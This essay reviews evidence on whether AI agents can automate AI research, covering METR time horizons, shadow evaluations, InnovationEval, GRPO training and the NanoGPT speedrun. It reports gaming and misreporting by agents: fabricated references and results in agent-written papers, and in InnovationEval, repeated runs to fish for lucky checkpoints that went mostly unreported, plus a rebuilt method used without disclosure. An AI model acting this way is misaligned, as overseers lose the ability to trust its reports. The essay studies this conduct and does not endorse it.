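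At that point an agent would have a 50% chance of completing a tidy task that takes an outsider a month. People who know a project work much faster. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors small jobs from METR's code and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held for long jobs, an agent would need a horizon of roughly 835 to 3,000 hours to replace a month of a maintainer's work, which would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings.

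The table below also adds the 3.2 to 6.5 doublings that correspond to the rough messiness estimate.

| Target, at 50% success | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of an outsider's work | 3.4 | 10 months | 13.5 months | 22 months |
| A month of a maintainer's work | 5.7 to 7.6 | 17 to 22 months | 23 to 30 months | 37 to 49 months |
| The same, as messy as a research paper | 8.9 to 14 | 26 to 41 months | 36 to 56 months | 57 to 90 months |

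The dates in the last row range from mid-2028 to late 2033. Requiring 80% success would add two and a half to three and a half doublings, based on the three newest models in the table of horizons.

The contractor gap probably shrinks on longer work, because an outsider has time to learn the code on a job lasting a month. METR compared times on only four of its own issues, each of which took the maintainers 5 to 20 minutes. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half, and the models never managed it in about 30 attempts. In another comparison, on four short software fixes, METR's contractors took about eight times as long as the estimate for an engineer who already knew the code. On two fixes estimated at one to four hours, they took only about 10% longer. Two tasks are weak evidence, but they suggest that the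 lower end of the 5-to-18 range is the better guide for long work, or even too high.

The meaning of a horizon of months is also unclear. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a list of limitations of his own method, including that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take people months involve working with others. An agent with a three-year horizon might replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or only someone who works entirely alone, and the tests could not show which. Doubling the horizon also would not double the share of work that agents can take over. An agent that needs help half as often may get stuck on harder problems that take a person longer to sort out.

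### Does human time measure difficulty for a model?

The extrapolation assumes that a task's difficulty for agents rises predictably with the time it takes people. This was broadly true across METR's 2025 suite, where the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation in average success. The relationship does not always hold elsewhere. In METR's comparison of fields, questions about longer videos were barely harder for models. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

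One task in Kwa and colleagues' suite involves finding a fact in a folder of papers. When they gave the files meaningless names, the time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 kept searching for that exact phrase although the file's name was slightly different. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

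Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

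This casts some doubt on the 89-day doubling time, because models released in 2024 started in the flat, easy part of the scale. GPT-4o's horizon was only about 5 minutes. But horizons grew almost as fast above that part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was already an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6's reached 12 hours a year later, which is one doubling roughly every 100 days. Two models with wide error bars are too few to establish a trend, but the recent speed does not seem to come mainly from the flat part of the scale.

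### Few long tasks, and all of them gradable

Critics have also attacked the data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier progress in 2025 was on tasks that take people between one and four hours, and the original suite had just 14 of these. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

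Some of these faults distort the trend less than they distort the horizons of individual models. If every contractor took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its true length, but the doubling time would stay the same. A sample with too many easy tasks also raises the horizons of all models together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, and in January Kwa still stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months.

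That answer works less well for the recent acceleration. If METR overestimated the length of only its longest tasks, only the newest models would appear more capable than they are. Kwa acknowledges this and credits a colleague with the point. Changing the task suite in January also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, so the slope depends on which tasks METR picks.

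A handful of tasks can greatly change a leading model's measured time horizon. When METR's March analysis left out the tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models changed by 5% to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from the machine learning tasks in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at three of those that its predecessor had often or always failed, and in 86% of attempts at a fourth. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR judged the results legitimate and noted that the model seems especially good at problems where it can keep improving a measured score.

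The most important objection for research is that AI companies train models on tasks that a program can grade, and METR's tasks can also be graded this way. A company may have trained on hundreds of similar tasks even if it has never seen the test tasks. Kwa concedes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own, which is hard. His colleagues found a gap between test results and real-world usefulness in ordinary software work. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems.

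Growth on gradable tasks could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable part of the companies' computing budgets and they can no longer expand it so quickly. The 196-day column in the table shows the effect of slowing to the older rate. METR's suite can't confirm or rule out a slowdown after the spring of 2026, because the best models had reached the limit of what it can measure.

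### What a slower trend would look like

The task length agents can handle might be shorter on messy research by a constant factor, or it might also grow more slowly. To show slower growth, researchers would have to test successive models on the same tidy and messy tasks and find that the ratio of the tidy task length to the messy one keeps growing.

Suppose the horizon on tidy tasks starts out ten times as long as the horizon on messy ones, and doubles every four months while the messy one doubles every eight. The ratio would be 28 after a year and 80 after two. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models share many of the same errors. A year of results might therefore be too little to show that the growth rates differ, but two years should be enough for a difference this large.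 The messy tasks would have to score well above 8 for messiness, and people would have to grade them by a fixed standard.

Success rates alone can mislead. They flatten out near 0% and 100%, so two groups of tasks can show the same rise in percentage points while their horizons grow at different speeds. METR found that its messier tasks improved as fast as the tidier ones, but their horizons may have grown at different speeds. If no model produces a useful design in the evaluation-design task from November, they all score zero, and the task can't show how fast they are improving.

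In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use agents. He claims that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. This bears directly on the question because it concerns growth on the kind of work that METR's tasks leave out.

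However, four months at one company is a short record. Naam also compares real work with a projected line, because METR had no reliable measurements at that level. And people change what they ask for as agents improve. If OpenAI's researchers began giving agents vaguer and harder problems over the summer, the success rate at a given length would fall even if the agents were getting better. Rerunning a fixed set of internal projects with each new model would rule out that explanation.

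## What happens when agents are given a whole research project?

Automatically scored tasks leave out much of what makes research messy. A more direct check is to give an agent a research question and judge what it hands in after running the whole project.

Early attempts mostly showed that an agent could produce a complete paper. The AI Scientist is a system that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript. One of its three papers met the review bar for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, according to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*. The bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70% of papers, compared with 32% at the main conference. The researchers had also picked the most promising outputs by hand.

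Peer review is a poor test of research ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that when NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones.

### Good papers, weak experiments

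*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the work behind papers written by AI agents. In this May 2026 test, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each. The agents chose their own questions, ran the experiments and wrote up the results with little guidance.

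An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025. But this reviewer's scores hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. It scored the human papers that ICLR had accepted only 0.25 points higher on average than those it had rejected, while human reviewers' scores for the two groups differed by 1.52 points.

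Scores fell once the reviewers, themselves agents, could see the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues then checked every paper against its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or wrong references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
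| Experiments too small for the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |

None of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. The most common fault was too little evidence, such as a single small dataset or one run of an experiment whose result depends on chance.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues developed a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote the paper then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders know where the difficulties are because they have spent months on the same problem.

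The first two shadow evaluations, published in July 2026, used papers submitted to NeurIPS. The research question in one was whether changing a language model's weights can separate, measure and control its personality traits. The task in the other was to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers for that data.

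Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, and a computer with internet access. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. People stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite.

The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the detector paper 1 ("strong reject"). They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify, and the writing hard to follow.

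The engineering went much better. The agents searched the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments, though nine of the 11 collaborators asked about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early approaches. The projects went wrong somewhere in the process of turning those ideas into convincing results.

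### Where the projects went wrong

The agent on the personality project planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. The first gave some positive results in a quick test, so the agent dropped the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The detector agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, using small experiments on data it had altered artificially. It had more than 100 hours left and spent them on a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

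Neither agent ever started over, though both could have handed the question to a subagent with an empty context window. They routinely used subagents for other jobs.

Each agent could send drafts to a reviewing subagent and to three outside review tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and its reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

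The agents left about 60% of the money for model use unspent. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

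To test whether the scaffold was the problem, the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time a loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing. It found a real dataset with shifted data, which the first agent had mostly worked without. But its main experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

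### Rediscovering a technique that works

In October 2026 Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which scores agents numerically instead of relying on expert grading. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a post-training method that beats a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

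Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. The gain apparently came from copying older methods that Sol had access to. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%.

The excluded gains came from repeating almost identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote in its logs that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol did not mention its repeats in its report.

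In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when the data didn't support them, and Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The same model behaved quite differently in InnovationEval, possibly because that test asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by luck, while a shadow evaluation gives no score until the experts read the paper. A handful of runs in different set-ups aren't enough to confirm this.

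Owen and Bye also tried to find out whether the agents lacked the idea or the ability to carry it out. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the work, and the SDPO paper was probably in the training data of both. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 set out to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

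### More computing power, or a better scaffold?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether faster hardware would help. They had Codex redo its papers on the eight topics that needed GPUs, using Nvidia H100 chips instead of the older A6000, with a matched budget. The papers' average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that the design of the experiments, rather than computing power, held the agent back.

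That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Codex planned the fewest experiments of the three agents, about six per paper, so it had the least use for faster chips. Kimi Code planned 13 and often failed to carry out its plans, but it never got the faster chips. The paper also describes the upgrade inconsistently, as one H100 in the set-up and eight in the results. The AI Scientist's papers did improve with more computing power, according to The Brighter Side of News.

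Still, the shadow evaluations partly support Zhang and colleagues' view, since the agents in those evaluations left resources unused and the reviewers complained about which experiments the agents had run. An agent that chose its experiments better would probably have more use for the extra chips.

The scaffold seems to matter more. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed a single agent for about ten weeks as it redesigned an image-recognition model. The agent tested around 100 hypotheses, one at a time, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. It kept each change only if the result beat the best so far.

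One early change produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark. The agent then went through dozens of hypotheses without progress. It started making progress again after the researchers let it search the literature and change the code more freely, while the underlying model stayed the same. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the study can't show which ones helped.

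Most of the agent's proposals were small and cautious. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this mainly to the rule for keeping changes. Under such a rule, the agent discards any change that makes results worse at first, even if it would have helped when combined with a second change. They attribute the rest to the agent itself, which became more cautious after bold ideas failed and stayed close to papers it already knew.

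People also had more influence on this project than the word "autonomous" suggests. When progress stalled again, the researchers told the agent to work on the model's structure instead of its settings. Later they listed five possible directions, and the agent tried versions of all five. The final design was usable on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, but did not match the best existing models.

A larger study from the same month, *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models on 36 tasks with clear goals, three times each, with 2 to 12 hours per run. Every task starts from a working program that could be better, and an automatic check scores each improvement. Switching GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code from the shared scaffold to their own made them more consistent but hardly changed their best results.

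These tasks don't require agents to choose a research question, but they do show where a project loses progress. Compared with other kinds of task, the agents were best on model development at producing changes that ran correctly, but worst at keeping their gains and recovering from setbacks. That fits the shadow evaluations, where the agents handled the engineering well but responded poorly when experiments failed.

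The study used language models as judges, and they rated only three of the 252 best solutions as new in method. This is weak evidence that agents can't invent methods, because the tasks reward a higher score whether or not the method is new.

### Habits and judgment

Some of these failures look like habits that training or a better scaffold could fix. Others look like poor judgment, because they persisted when people changed the model, the scaffold or the instructions. The table roughly sorts them.

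| Failure | Likely type | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping with money left | Habit | Sol spent its whole budget when a loop kept restarting it |
| Breaking the page limit | Habit | A simple program can check the length |
| Inventing results and references | Mostly habit | Rates differed up to 15-fold between agents in the test by Zhang and colleagues |
| Making only small changes | Mostly habit | The rule for keeping changes encouraged it |
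| Settling on an approach too early | Unclear | Agents did it despite instructions to explore for longer |
| Never starting again | Unclear | Agents had the tools to do it, but no scaffold forced them to |
| Rejecting ideas on weak evidence | Judgment | It happened with different models and scaffolds |
| Answering criticism with caveats | Judgment | Reviews named the problems while there was money to fix them |

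The spending problem may be only partly temporary. The loop stopped Sol from finishing early, but Sol still did not save money for the larger experiments. A scaffold could reserve part of the budget for each stage, but someone would still have to decide how much.

Kirgis and colleagues had noticed in pilot runs that the agents committed early, and they tried to prevent it. They told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing anything, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still settled early. The rule was weak because the agent's own subagent could lift it. A strict minimum might work better, but it would guarantee only that the agent spends the time, and the detector agent had more than enough time after its first 14 hours.

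Fable 5.1's attempt at SDPO is the clearest example of an agent rejecting an idea on weak evidence, because other researchers had already shown that the idea works. The agent's code may have been faulty, or it may have stopped too soon, but either way it dropped a good method because of a few failed runs. Fable 5 made a similar mistake when Kirgis and colleagues asked it to improve their scaffold after the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example.

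Even the people who ran the shadow evaluations disagree about why agents don't act on criticism. Some of the co-authors think the agents lack creativity, and others think they become locked into their first approach. Lock-in may be easier to fix, because a scaffold could pass the question to a fresh agent after every rejection, with a short list of what has failed. That wouldn't help if agents lack creativity, since the fresh agent would run out of ideas too. Nobody seems to have tried such a scaffold on the two papers.

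In pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off, the agents only skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Turning reasoning on improved both the literature review and the papers, but the main failures remained.

All of the failures in the table are contingent barriers, since a perfect agent would not make them. The habits may disappear with the next scaffold, but it is harder to say how soon judgment will improve. One part of judgment may already be improving quickly. Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that, when somebody else has chosen the problem, Claude Opus 5.5 needs less than half as much compute as human experts to reach the same score.

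### Few cases and older models

The shadow evaluations used two papers and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew they were reviewing AI-written papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To offset this, the team brought in collaborators with other views, who gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. The team also published the reviews and much of the logs. AI reviewers found many of the same flaws, so bias among the human reviewers probably explains little of the result.

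The task may have pushed the agents towards weak papers. They had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. They also had only six days for a question the authors had spent months on, although they didn't use all six days.

InnovationEval has so far used only one technique, SDPO, which its inventors had already shown to work. Many human projects find no such technique, so a team of people with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO. Without a result from such a team, the 15% shows how far the agents were from a successful paper, but it is weak evidence of how they compare with a typical researcher.

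Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their main tests because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, they may account for part of Fable 5's failure there.

It is also unclear how much open-ended research AI companies need. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay, members of the shadow evaluation team expect fast progress wherever success is easy to check, such as in making existing models more efficient. They doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress, but nobody has measured how much progress it could bring.

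Newer models have since replaced all the ones that took these tests without knowing the answer. How the newer models would do is hard to predict from their other scores. Even for Sol, METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Rerunning an old test doesn't work well either, because newer models may have read the paper by then, as happened with Astra and Fable 5.1. Each new round needs an unpublished question and authors willing to grade the answers.

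Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by November 2026. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee. Those tasks were not whole machine learning projects, so the results don't show whether the newest models would still give up on a good idea after a few failed runs.

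## Why does training on checkable tasks remove some barriers faster than others?

In whole research projects, agents mostly coped with the engineering but went wrong when they had to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing. This is partly because of how companies train them. A model can practise on huge numbers of coding tasks because a program can check within seconds whether code passes its tests, whereas finding out whether a research question was worth asking may take a year.

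### Learning from a group of attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, gets a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. A reward is verifiable if an automatic check computes it, for example by running a test or measuring a loss. One well-documented way to train on such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it with a mathematics model, DeepSeekMath, and later used it on a larger scale for DeepSeek-R1 (*OR Else*, 2026). Other companies may use different methods.

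The model makes several attempts at the same task. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software compares each reward with the average across the attempts. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely. It also limits how much one update can change the model.

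The comparison gives each attempt a number, its group-relative advantage:

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

R_i is the reward of attempt i, μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they vary. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for right-or-wrong rewards. The example below calculates σ as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, by averaging the squared distances of the rewards from μ over the whole group and taking the square root.

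Suppose 2 of 8 attempts at a programming problem pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Successes out of 8 | Average reward | σ | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
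| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out that this is common on hard problems, where most attempts score 0. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. Training therefore works best on tasks the model already solves occasionally. Today's agents would learn very little from a reward given only for an excellent research paper.

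A score on a continuous scale, such as a model's loss, avoids this problem because two attempts rarely get the same number. But luck then matters more. If eight attempts are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, dividing by σ turns these differences into advantages as large as those that real differences in quality would produce.

Long tasks are also harder to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, gives every token in an attempt the same value. A research project contains thousands of decisions. If the project fails and receives only one score at the end, training makes the model less likely to repeat its clever experiments as well as its mistakes. Separating the good decisions from the bad would require training on many more projects.

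### What makes a research task trainable

A good training score takes few resources to compute, arrives quickly, depends little on luck, and is hard to raise without doing the actual work. METR (2026) used similar criteria in July to choose a research problem for comparing agents with people. It also wanted a problem with a single well-defined measure and steady progress, because when progress comes from occasional breakthroughs, it is hard to tell how much a given effort achieves.

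The rough ranking below orders tasks from easiest to hardest to train on. It draws on METR's criteria and on Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The times are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Task | Possible score | Time per score | Main weakness of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel (a small program that runs on a GPU) | Running time, if the output stays correct | Seconds to minutes | The code may be fast or correct only on the test inputs |
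| Improve a small model's training | Validation loss, the error on text kept out of training | Minutes to hours | Luck, and gains that vanish in larger models |
| Fix a known fault in a trained model | Results on benchmarks for that fault | An hour or so | The model may get worse at something else |
| Build new training tasks for models | Whether a model trained on them improves | Days | Flawed tasks are hard to spot |
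| Change how a frontier model trains | Performance after a large run | Weeks to months | Each score can cost millions of dollars |
| Choose a research direction | Whether the work turned out to matter | Months to years | Nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced |

Work on the tasks in the upper rows can help with those in the lower rows. A team can try a change on a small model before paying for a large run, and a change that helps the small model sometimes helps the large one too. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, came out of a contest to train a tiny language model quickly. Developers later used it to train larger models such as Kimi K2.

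### 864 times as much feedback

The less time each score takes, the more practice a model gets. One GPU running five-minute experiments produces 288 scores a day, which is 864 times as much feedback as it would produce running three-day experiments. These figures leave out the time for starting and grading runs.

| Experiment | Scores per GPU-day | GPU time for a group of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
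| Five minutes on one GPU | 288 | 40 minutes |
| 30 minutes on one GPU | 48 | 4 hours |
| 86 seconds on eight GPUs, averaged over eight runs | 16 | 12 hours |
| Three days on one GPU | 0.33 | 24 days |

A company could also get 288 scores a day from three-day runs by buying 864 GPUs. But it would still wait three days for the first score, and the model would not improve in the meantime. Slow experiments directly limit anyone's research, but in training they also limit how fast a model can learn to do research.

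Greenblatt argues that a quick check helps both in training and on the job, where the agent can use it too. The agent writes a test suite, runs it, fixes what failed and tries again, so a bad decision usually wastes only some time. He thinks this second effect is larger. In his view, agents perform much worse on tasks that only their developers can check than on tasks they can check themselves, and only a little worse still on tasks that nobody can check easily.

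### Where the scores are cheap

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent tune the training of a small language model by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that his system, autoresearch, ran 700 experiments in two days. Twenty of them led to improvements, which together gave an 11% speedup in training a somewhat larger model. Karpathy had already spent months tuning his training setup by hand. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that affect one another.

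Anthropic's training-code task is similarly easy to score, and Claude's speedup on it rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, doubling every 2.7 months on average. Few other measures of research skill have risen that quickly. But code that experts have worked on for years leaves much less room for such gains.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a better test of that case. In this public contest, entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026) reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library, account for a speedup of about 21-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ideas. But many of the simple changes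 used techniques that other researchers had worked hard to invent.

The official history credits AI agents with four of the records, each shared with a person. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but they looked much like recent human contributions. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human competitor had noticed. Nobody has published how many attempts failed before these records.

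METR then ran agents on the contest itself, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds and spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that people need roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1%. On that estimate, human work was better value than Opus 4.8 for budgets above $3,300, and better value than GPT-5.5 for budgets above $2,300. Both thresholds would fall below $200 if each 1% took only $1,000 of human labour.

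GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would accept around 70% of the two models' ideas but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help less with other models. One of the human contestants told METR that a lack of ideas had held people back more than a lack of computing power.

The AI company Prime Intellect reports results more favourable to agents, using a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs, and the better of the two needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. A larger experiment in August, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, gave 18 models no internet access and started them at 3,290 steps, when the best human entry needed 2,600.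 Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8% in about one day. GPT-5.5 had done far better in May, when it had a much larger computing budget and could probably build on other people's entries.

None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found the same ideas, all similar to published ones, and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that each made results worse alone, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

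In the whole-project tests, agents rejected ideas on weak evidence, which looked like a failure of judgment. Fable 5 largely avoided this in the speedrun, probably in part because trying again is easy there. Its successor, however, gave up on a known good method in Epoch's test. Some of what looks like poor judgment may therefore be a missing skill that agents can learn where feedback is fast.

### Automated alignment researchers

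Agents have also done well on questions about the behaviour of AI models, provided someone had first turned the question into a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) tested them on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The score measures how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a fully trained strong model a method closes. Two human researchers closed 23% in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

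The best method also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on code. The runner-up closed 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it sold to customers, it found no statistically significant gain. The agents had apparently learned to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with. Anthropic says it picked this problem because it was unusually easy to score.

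*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, guarded against this kind of narrow success. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small models, such as flattery, deception and making things up. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, and the study then tested the final methods on another benchmark the agents had never seen. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark, and the gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

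The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap to a perfect score on average, and Claude closed about 85%. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic.

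The agents reached about the same scores in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs that didn't. A good starting direction seems to matter far less when an agent can try 150 methods in two days than it would if the agent could try only three.

Some of the gains came with losses that the score barely reflected. The safety check rejected a method only if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and it used so few test questions that it could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following ability fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues state that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

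### Months of software, days of research

Greenblatt's post compares agents' progress on software and AI research under nearly the same conditions. He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with a scaffold he had written. He gave the agents two easily checked software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years, and they completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a difficult AI research task that was also easy to check, they completed between a few days and a little over a week of useful work.

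An automatic check was evidently not enough for the agents to do well on the research task. The task started from something experts had already optimised, as in the NanoGPT contest, and further progress depended on new ideas. The agents spent most of their time on small adjustments, chose poorly among the ideas they had, and waited for long runs to finish. A software project offers thousands of tasks that obviously need doing, so an agent can keep making progress without a good idea.

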